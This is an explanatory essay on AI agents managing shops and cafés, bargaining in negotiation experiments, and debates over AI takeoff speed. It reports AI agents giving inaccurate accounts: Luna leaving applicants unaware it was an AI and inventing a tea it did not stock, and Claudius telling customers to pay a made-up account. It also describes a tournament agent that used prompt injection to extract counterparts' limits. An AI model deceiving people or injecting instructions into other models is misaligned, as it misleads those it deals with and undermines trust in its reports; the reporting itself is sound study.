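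*On Running a Real Business*, a page that Luna wrote for the shop's website, lists decisions that no person approved beforehand, such as orders for tinned seafood and changes to the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to "the Board". Luna also writes on the page that it alone is responsible for the shop's results, a strange claim given that its employer pays the wages and the rent.

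Luna made some ordinary mistakes, such as buying too many scented candles and scheduling too few people for busy weekends. It corrected the schedule after talking to the team. Other mistakes concerned honesty. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, since the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. In a telephone interview with NBC, it explained why a certain brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop does not sell tea. Moneywise reports that within minutes Luna emailed a correction and admitted that it tends to make up plausible details under pressure.

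### The first dismissal

Luna's hardest management problem was an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and sometimes left the shop closed for hours. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training. It had written an attendance policy in April, but the employee handbook was no longer in its memory, so it never applied the policy.

The employee also ignored direct instructions. Barmann, drawing on Andon Labs' own blog post, reports that Luna approved a request to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew approval, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day, the employee announced a second trip to the shops, and Luna ordered them to stop because nobody else was minding the store.

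In August, people at Andon Labs intervened and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning, then dismissal. The company reviewed the dismissal recommendation and carried it out. Luna then proposed filling the vacancy with someone who had missed the first interview.

The case is weak evidence that an AI can handle a dismissal, because Andon Labs asked the AI a nearly leading question. It is better evidence that this AI could not enforce a rule by itself. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

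Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages.

The shop has made sales but no profit. By August its balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, and Petersson blamed lenient management. Lenience probably explains only a small part of the drop. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, four months' rent would account for $30,000 of it. In September, when the balance was about $60,000, an SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts. Even punctual employees can't sell anything when the shop is empty. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

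### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona in charge and people making the coffee. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bakeries and wholesalers. According to Fortune (2026), it also advertised for baristas, read their CVs, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Mona did these jobs largely through forms, emails and calls.

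Mona had more trouble with the daily orders. On some days the café had far too much bread, and on others Mona ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

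Some of these stories sound worse than they are. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, which reporters found very funny. If the baristas used 30 a day between them, the gloves would last 100 days, so the order was large but defensible. The 6,000 napkins would last a busy café a few weeks.

By May the café had taken in more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on setting up. Six months later the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, and that on most days there were fewer than 10 purchases. Even at $10 each, those purchases would bring in under $100 a day, compared with about $200 or more in the first weeks. Some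 of the early customers had presumably come just once, to see the AI café.

Mona made matters worse when it stopped buying pastries and all other fresh food. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese account of the café in November, Mona did this because it saw over the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Office workers came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, and some said they wouldn't be back. By then, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

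An example shows the mistake. Suppose a bun costs the café $1 and sells for $4. If Mona orders 20 and sells 12, the café throws away eight but still makes $48 − $20 = $28. If she orders none, the café wastes no buns, but it makes no money from them and also loses coffee sales to people who would have bought a coffee with their bun.

### Errands for strangers

Luna and Mona each direct a few people whom they interviewed. AI agents on the website RentAHuman instead hire strangers for single errands. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site in early February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates and get paid in cryptocurrency after they finish a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The errands include checking that a shop exists at its stated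 address and filming an ordinary hour of one's day.

In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups. Signing up takes little effort, and the lawyer who wrote the article did it mostly out of curiosity, so the count measures interest rather than completed errands. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes an earlier stage, when the site claimed over 70,000 people but researchers could see only 83 profiles. It had about 70 agents, or one for every thousand people it claimed. One agent offered $40 for collecting a parcel from the post office. Thirty people applied, but none of them collected it.

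The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises WIRED reporter Reece Rogers's two-day attempt to find work on the site. He received no offers at $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but got no reply. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He tried a third job and still earned nothing.

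One reporter's two days on the site in its opening weeks cannot show how it works now. The post office errand is more informative because it attracted willing workers and offered decent pay. The agent or its owner still had to pick one of the thirty, tell that person where to go, and check that they had gone. An Uber driver's app does all of this without conversation, but only because Uber built a system around one kind of job.

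### What workers thought of it

Applicants in the hiring experiment did not mind the AI interviewer much. In the 2025 version of the paper, 78% of those who had a choice of interviewer chose the AI, and applicants rated their interviews about equally highly with either interviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reviews earlier studies of highly automated interviews, which found differences in how fair applicants thought the process was and how much control they felt they had. Those studies examined two-way communication as one possible reason for the differences. If that explanation is right, an interviewer that can answer questions should bother applicants less than one that only records their replies.

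Managing someone every day is different from interviewing them for a few minutes, and the evidence on it comes from a handful of people. One clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum* that the AI, Luna, was a "decent manager", and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off. But he also felt that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna asked him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignored the request to avoid leaving the sales floor empty. He may be more patient than most workers, since he chose to work for an AI and stayed.

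Messages have been a more common complaint. Mona often wrote to baristas when they were off duty, as PC Gamer reports, and Rogers found Adi's reminders unpleasant. A human manager who wants to send ten messages usually gets tired or embarrassed writing them. An agent can write them with almost no effort, but people still need time to read them. A human manager also can't watch a shop all day, but Luna can check the camera footage at any time, and it updated the employee handbook after it saw somebody using a phone during a quiet period.

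### Which failures were about language?

The table sorts the failures at the two businesses by their most likely cause. Some would fit in more than one row.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Language | A customer asked for an "Olipop", a brand of soda, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops |
| Memory | Luna lost track of its own attendance policy; Mona seems to have forgotten what it had already ordered |
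| Planning | Luna scheduled too few people at weekends; Mona ordered too much bread or none, then gave up fresh food to avoid waste |
| Knowledge of the site | Mona bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove; Luna kept asking a clerk to pick up a "coaster" that was an electrical cover built into the floor |
| Honesty | Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, and it explained its choice of a tea that it did not stock |
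| Authority | An employee went to buy snacks after Luna had withdrawn permission; a clerk ignored some requests |

The soda is the only clear language error, and the customer corrected it in one sentence. The telephone on the café wall, which customers can use to complain to Mona, may involve another error. According to Kenh14, it just repeats the opening hours. The model may be failing to understand the customers, or the phone may be playing a recorded message that has nothing to do with the model. Otherwise, the staff seem to have understood their instructions well enough, but some of those instructions were bad.

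Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's odd purchases on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Once the record of an old order no longer fits, the model can't use it. Engineers can work around much of this with ordinary software. A stock ledger would show how many napkins are in the cupboard, and dispatch software like Uber's already keeps similar records without being able to converse. A calendar could hold back messages to people who are off duty. The order to stop buying fresh food is harder to prevent with such software, because Mona had the right information and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

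A system's authority over workers depends on things outside the model. Uber can replace a driver who refuses a trip, but Luna had only one clerk in the shop and could not stop the clerk from walking out. Its warnings also had no consequences for months. A human manager running the shop by telephone from another city would have had some of the same trouble, but would probably have remembered sooner than Luna did that she could recommend a dismissal.

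Unlike the other failures, the honesty failures arise from using language. An app that only offers workers an "Accept" button can't make up a tea or let an applicant believe it is human. Luna made up the tea much as Cicero made up an excuse for its server failure.

### Is mastery enough?

Mastering language was never likely to be enough to run a café well, because many articulate people would do it badly. But a person who can negotiate a bakery contract in good Swedish nearly always knows not to order 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The staff could not assume that Mona knew such ordinary facts, and they learned which ones it lacked as the deliveries arrived.

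Better language would have fixed very little in these two businesses. Someone could object that these were failures of functional competence, and that a system with such gaps in its practical knowledge has not mastered language. Mastery defined that broadly might come close to being enough, but it would include stock control and firing late employees. An engineer could then no longer use the definition to decide whether to work on the system's language or on something else.

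How far this applies to other businesses is uncertain. Both businesses are tiny, the same company set them up, and no human manager ran a similar shop with the same lease and budget. Shops that sell candles and board games to passers-by often fail under human managers too. Reporters also repeat the funniest mistakes, and nobody has published a count of the orders that Luna and Mona got right. Luna's model is older than the best ones now available, which may remember and plan better, although changing Mona's model did not bring back the pastries.

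The hiring and support experiments are much stronger evidence, and they suggest a division of labour that already works: the model handles one conversation, while a person or another program keeps the records, has the information about the premises and makes the final decision. A model managing people alone would have to do all of this or recognise when to ask. Mona ordered the eggs without asking the baristas what the kitchen contained, although it had the language skills to ask.

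## How well do language-using systems bargain and trade with people?

Mona's mistake was obvious once the eggs arrived, but a trader who fails to ask a question may never notice the loss, because accounts don't include better deals that nobody proposed. Conversation can improve on a posted price mainly by helping traders find such deals.

### What a price leaves out

Suppose the site manager needs a staircase, and a joiner offers to deliver one in four weeks. The manager would pay up to €10,000, and the staircase would cost the joiner €9,000 to make. If they can exchange only prices, they might settle on €9,500, which leaves each €500 better off. But the crew can't start work upstairs until the stairs are in, so the manager would save €1,500 for each week the joiner finished early. Each of those weeks would cost the joiner €500 in overtime, but neither knows the other's figure.

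| Delivery | Price | Manager's gain | Joiner's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | €9,500 | €500 | €500 | €1,000 |
| 3 weeks | €10,500 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| 2 weeks | €11,500 | €1,500 | €1,500 | €3,000 |

Delivery in two weeks triples the total. The joiner concedes on the date and the manager concedes on the price, and each gains more than they give up. Negotiators call this logrolling. The two would not discover this trade if they only exchanged prices for a staircase delivered in four weeks.

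A form could produce the same gain if the joiner had thought to include a box for the delivery date. Conversation has a clearer advantage over a form when nobody has thought of the issue beforehand. For example, the manager might mention that the crane is idle on Thursdays, and the joiner might then realise that the stairs could arrive in one piece instead of six.

Conversation can also build trust. The manager can't tell from a price whether the joiner will turn up, but the joiner can describe earlier jobs and admit that one was late. Such accounts are easy to fake, so they help most when the manager can check some of the details.

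Talking can also leave the manager worse off. If the manager accidentally reveals that stairs in two weeks would be worth €13,000, the joiner can ask for €12,900. The total gain is still €3,000, but the manager now gets only €100 of it, less than the €500 from bargaining by price alone.

### A tournament between agents

In the largest test of AI bargaining, AI agents negotiated with one another rather than with people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for the agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so entrants could gain an advantage only through their instructions.

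Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the agents in the final tournament bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The chair negotiation was only about price, while the rental contract had several issues, so the agents could concede on one in return for gains on another. The organisers scored each agent on what it won for itself, what the two sides gained together, the impression it made on its counterpart, and how few messages it needed.

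Warm agents did better on all the main measures. They asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, both of which were associated with reaching deals. Dominant agents were especially good at winning value for themselves, but they tended to have longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

An example with invented success rates shows how a tough agent can win better terms and still lose overall. In the negotiations with several issues, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and it got 500 if there was no deal. Suppose a tough agent averages 2,000 points per deal but reaches a deal only 70% of the time, while a warm one averages 1,800 and reaches a deal 90% of the time:

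tough: 0.7 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 500 = 1,550

warm: 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 500 = 1,670

The link between warmth and success may not be entirely causal, because entrants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The "impression" scores also came from language models filling in a questionnaire designed for people. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

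One of the agents that won the most for itself used prompt injection, slipping instructions to another model into an ordinary message, to get its counterparts to reveal what they would accept. When they later offered less, it asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" This is an extreme form of the manager's €13,000 problem, since a joiner could hardly get the figure just by ordering the manager to reveal it. Ratings from the agent's counterparts put it in the bottom 12% of all agents.

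The agent that earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues had instructions to analyse its own priorities, its limits and the other side's likely interests before making an offer, and to keep this analysis hidden. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gains, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest rating in the competition.

These negotiations were also cheap. Negotiating the rental contract took about 5,650 input tokens and 1,170 output tokens on average, which cost less than a fifth of a cent at the model's prices. Shops set fixed prices partly because clerks don't have time to haggle over every item, but software can haggle so cheaply that cost is no longer much of a reason to avoid it.

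### Hearing without using

Understanding what the other side wants is only useful if the agent acts on it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what their counterparts valued. The agents understood this early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They often made concessions on things the other side cared about without asking for enough in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what either side valued. In the staircase example, a joiner who bargained this way would understand that the manager was in a hurry and promise delivery in two weeks, but would not charge for the overtime.

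*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared models with human negotiators on a bargain in which the seller's lowest acceptable price was $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Sellers running on three small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest price early, although their instructions forbade it. A buyer who learned that price could offer $225,000, which is $5,000 less than people typically settled for. People also used active listening and probing questions as their main strategy in 30% of cases, compared with under 5% for every model. Better models have since replaced these, but Cosentino and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that newer agents still have trouble turning information into an advantage.

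### When the other side is a person

People may not treat an AI agent as they would another person. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) call the evidence on this mixed, and experiments from 2026 show why.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people in a laboratory divide 100 points with either another person or an agent based on a GPT model. One side proposed a split, and the other accepted it or made a counter-offer, for up to three stages. Each new stage reduced the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%, so an even split was worth 50 points each at the first stage but 30 and 20 at the second.

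People offered more to other people than to the AI agent. In some sessions, the agent's earnings could go to another participant. This made people more willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent, but it did not make their own offers significantly more generous.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to share 12 points. Any two members could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all of them were people, and nobody knew their own label. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned £0.725 a round and those labelled "Human" earned £0.879, a difference of about 18%. Players labelled "AI" earned less mainly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. Being left out of deals accounted for less than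 a third of the gap.

The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding about offers. In both experiments, people were not noticeably more generous to an AI when they knew a person might benefit. Someone who sends an agent to bargain may therefore get a worse deal even if the agent bargains perfectly. Companies also have a reason to hide that their negotiator is an AI. However, both experiments used simple games about dividing points, and a supplier who wants a contract may care much less about whether a person or an AI is offering it.

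Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total gains, according to Vaccaro and Curhan's summary. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and language models played their suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the gains. The limit to structured offers seems to have hurt the people in that case, perhaps because they could not explain why a large order was risky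 for them.

### A shopkeeper open to persuasion

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, so customers could flatter it, which they can't do with a vending machine. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without disclosing this to Claudius.

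The shop sold snacks and drinks until an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then bought many of them and sold them at a loss.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and some got discounts after it had quoted a price. It gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. If a shop buys a drink for $2.40 and sells it for $3.00, a 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25, and the shop loses 15 cents on each sale.

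Claudius also failed to profit from what customers told it. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. A posted price would never have revealed that anyone was willing to pay so much.

Claudius also made mistakes that customers hadn't talked it into. For a while, it told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and it once promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

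Claudius did better in the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company moved it to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and let it see customer records and what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its prices rose, its delivery estimates got longer, and weeks when the shop lost money became rare. The business expanded to New York and London.

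Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, so some of the generosity continued in another form. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks helped far more than Cash did.

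Several changes happened at once, and the employees were also tiring of asking for discounts, so the improvement doesn't measure how much harder the agent had become to persuade. People could still talk it into strange things. One employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January, and the agents drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price had risen to $1.00, the shop would have owed the customer $140. Both agents supported the deal until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted this, then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job.

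Anthropic suspects that the models gave in because they had been trained to be helpful. If so, different training could make an agent firmer without making it worse at language. Human salespeople also get talked into bad deals, which is why many firms limit the discount they can give without approval.

### Agents on both sides of a flea market

In December 2025, Anthropic had agents trade on behalf of 69 employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents traded with one another on Slack. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

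The experiment was more realistic than a points game because people wanted these goods and kept them, but the bargaining was again between agents. The owners thought the deals were about fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, although one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

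People hardly noticed the difference between the two models and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus, but if people were equally likely to prefer either, at least 17 would choose Opus about one time in six. Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

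Project Deal shows that agents can trade in open conversation, but it had no comparison group trading through posted prices, so it can't show how much the conversation added. In one exchange, a seller asked $75 for a used bicycle, an agent whose owner had asked it to talk like a weary cowboy offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Two programs could have reached that price by exchanging three numbers, although the cowboy also pointed out that the bicycle needed repairs. Posted prices would have worked less well for the employee whose agent offered a free day out with her dog.

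Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) gives researchers a simulated market in which to study such trade under controlled conditions. Agents for invented customers search for invented businesses, ask them questions, negotiate and pay. Because the simulation covers the whole process, researchers can measure customers' overall gains, which depend on choosing a suitable business as well as getting a discount. They can also test whether a business can manipulate the customers' agents.

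Agents can also agree to bad prices. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models haggle with each other over real consumer products. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought it. The article also reports that weaker selling agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers did when both agents were equally capable. A payment program that rejects anything over $500 would prevent the iPhone mistake without a better negotiator.

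### Where a posted price still works better

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate some purchases with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026). Walmart's chatbot renegotiates terms with smaller suppliers and has closed most of its negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. That is a gain if nobody at Walmart would otherwise have had time to talk to those suppliers. But a high closing rate doesn't show that both sides got good terms, since a small supplier may accept poor ones if it has no other customer as large as Walmart. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) note in *Brave new procurement deals* that buyers have been using such tools for non-critical purchases, where a bad deal does limited damage.

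A posted price is still better for cheap, standard goods that a shop sells to many strangers. The only thing to discuss about a can of cola is its price, so a conversation can't uncover a deal that is better for both sides, but it does give every customer a chance to argue. Suppose a shop makes $120 a week by selling 200 cans at a profit of 60 cents each. It would lose all of that profit if two customers a week each talked its agent into giving them a $60 tungsten cube.

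Fixed prices also protect people who have a weaker agent or none. In Project Deal, using the smaller model cost people money without their noticing, but everyone pays the same for a can with a marked price. Standard goods with many bidders can be sold by auction, as advertising space is, and eloquence doesn't help bidders there either.

Conversation is worth the risk when the two sides can change what they are trading. The staircase is a good example because the date, the crane and the delivery method all affect its value. A used bicycle is a borderline case because its condition matters but there is little else to arrange.

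A company can also let a language model discuss the deal while ordinary software sets the minimum price. The joiner's agent could talk freely about dates, cranes and earlier jobs, while the software would add up the materials and overtime and reject any price below that total. For a two-week staircase, it would refuse anything under €10,000. The agent could still give away most of the gain above that limit. The software would also count only the costs that somebody had entered, so if the agent promised to paint the stairs as well, a person or another program would have to catch it.

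## How does the route to language affect how fast AI becomes useful?

Much of the work of directing, trading and serving requires both language and practical reasoning. An agent working for a joiner, for example, has to work out what a staircase costs to avoid losing the joiner money, and has to talk with people to learn that the crane is idle on Thursdays. An AI system could gain these two abilities in either order, and the order affects how suddenly it becomes useful.

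### A small model

The formula below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

usefulness = s × k + (1 − s) × min(k, c)

Here, s is the share of the work that fits fixed menus, k is the system's general competence, and c is its command of language, each on a scale from 0 to 1. How well the system does menu work depends only on its competence. On other work, it does as well as the weaker of its two abilities, hence the "min".

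Suppose 30% of the work fits menus. A very competent system with almost no language (k = 0.9, c = 0.1) scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If it then learns language and c reaches 0.9, its score more than doubles to 0.90, although it is no better at planning. A system that has language first (c = 0.9) and grows in competence from 0.1 to 0.9 never makes such a jump, because its usefulness equals k throughout.

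In this example, the jump equals 0.8 × (1 − s), so it shrinks as menus cover more of the work. Accenture's estimate that language tasks take up 62% of working time would make s 0.38 and the jump 0.50, while McKinsey's estimate of 25% would make s 0.75 and the jump 0.20. Menus could replace some of the talking that both consultancies counted, so both values for the jump might be too high.

### The routes compared

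The table shows usefulness at different levels of competence, again with 30% of the work fitting menus.

| General competence (k) | Language first, from text (c = 0.9) | Language borrowed, with losses (c = 0.6) | Language still to come (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

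Borrowed language gets a value of 0.6 here because a planner and its language model lose information where they connect. This loss does no harm until the planner is good enough that the connection limits its usefulness. Improving the connection later raises usefulness from 0.69 to 0.90, a much smaller increase than the one from 0.34.

A system that learned by acting among speakers would gain language and competence together, so its usefulness would equal k, as it does for a system trained on text. But the formula leaves out time, and learning among speakers could take far longer to reach the same level because human teachers are slow and expensive.

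The formula also treats language and competence as separate, though language models seem to have got much of their competence from text. If broad reasoning is hard to build without language, a system may never reach k = 0.9 while c is still 0.1, which is the most dramatic case in the table. A single number for competence is also crude, since Luna was much better at briefing painters than at enforcing rules. And half-competent work is often worth much less than half as much. For example, a crane controller that dropped one load in ten would be worth far less than 90% of the normal price.

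### A latecomer in a world that already talks

If engineers finish a wordless planner with k = 0.9 today, they can connect it to an existing language model within weeks, without waiting for someone to invent one.

Existing models also leave the planner less to add once it can talk. Say that they have a competence of 0.5 and a command of language of 0.9. Before the planner can converse, customers can use it for the menu work and use language models for the rest:

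0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

When the planner gains language, the total rises by 0.28 to 0.90. If language models did not already exist, the increase would be 0.56, twice as large.

Chatbots already in use might also make the remaining economic change faster, though smaller. A firm that lets a chatbot buy its cement has already given it a budget, access to email and a place in the daily routine. A better system could take over that role in an afternoon, whereas the first chatbot probably had to wait months for people to agree on its access.

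### Would weaker systems change the economy first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects weak AI systems to transform the economy before very powerful ones exist. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

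Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money. The human brain is the obvious counterexample, because it resembles a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have not built even part of a power station. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find and sell useful systems before they build an incredibly capable one.

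Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. The first nuclear reactor was very nearly able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it could, but being close was of no use. He also thinks society would hold weak systems back. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval and manufacturing take months. In another example, which bears directly on language, an AI system might be able to drive cars but can't put them on the road if it can't also influence officials.

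A reader of the debate compared Yudkowsky's view to a steam locomotive with one part missing. People can push it at 1 km/h, and once they fit the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. Language would have been a good candidate for the missing part, since even a brilliant planner would struggle to hire people without it. But fluent models have existed for several years without a sharp acceleration in world output. If a part is still missing, it is something else, such as reliability or the ability to run a long project. This is evidence against language as the last missing part, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose argument did not depend on which part was missing.

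The two views can also be hard to tell apart in economic statistics. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest, and shows that the AI part can grow for years before it has much effect on the total. If AI starts at 0.1% of the economy and triples every year while the rest grows by 3%, total growth is still under 5% in the third year, but reaches 37% in the sixth, 78% in the seventh and 129% in the eighth. This growth just passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If the AI part grew fivefold each year instead, it would fail the test, even though AI's own growth would be just as regular.

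### Imitation and services

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on AI strategy, argued in 2023 that language models are a reason to expect a slower takeoff. A language model learns to reproduce what people write, so he argued that its progress should slow near the level of the best human writing, because training it to imitate wouldn't push it far past that level. He thought several years of transformative growth were plausible before more extreme changes.

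He compared the models to a large workforce of experts who are fast and very cheap, but slightly drunk and working from home. Companies would first use them to give advice, manage established processes and perhaps write software. Research and running whole organisations would be harder, and for a while people working with AI would do better at them than AI alone.

Cotton-Barratt also described two ways models could surpass the human level. Developers could train them further on tasks with a clear measure of success, or build software around them that gives them more time to reflect. The first is now routine, as in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and is not imitation. His argument is therefore more useful for explaining why fluent models did not immediately become superhuman at everything than for predicting how much longer that will take.

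Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offered another reason to doubt that one machine would suddenly acquire everything it lacked. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services, and used language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. If language is a service, any planner can use a language system instead of learning language itself.

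Drexler had pictured many specialised systems. He later acknowledged that language models had turned out differently, with one general technology providing translation, tutoring and programming. His forecast of the technology was wrong in an important respect, but the economic point still holds. Once anyone rents out access to a language model, c rises for all the systems that can connect to it, and few of them will go years without language.

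### A different kind of AI

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a sudden takeoff for reasons that have little to do with AI learning language late. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, and that superintelligence will come from a much more efficient kind of AI that learns as the human brain does. He estimates that once such a system did anything impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, which would take between zero and two years.

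Very few people would use it in the meantime. Byrnes guesses that it could learn everything from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, so its makers would not need early sales to pay for a data centre. Instead of spending a month turning the current version into a product, an engineer could use that time to make it far better. The makers might also delay releasing it while they studied it.

Byrnes says that such a system would have to work its way up to human understanding instead of copying it from text. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but taking it well beyond that level took little extra work. He says the new system would have to use language, among other things, before anybody saw it as a step towards general intelligence. In the small model, c and k would both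 go from near 0 to near 1 within two years. Usefulness would leap, and giving the system language earlier would not have prevented this.

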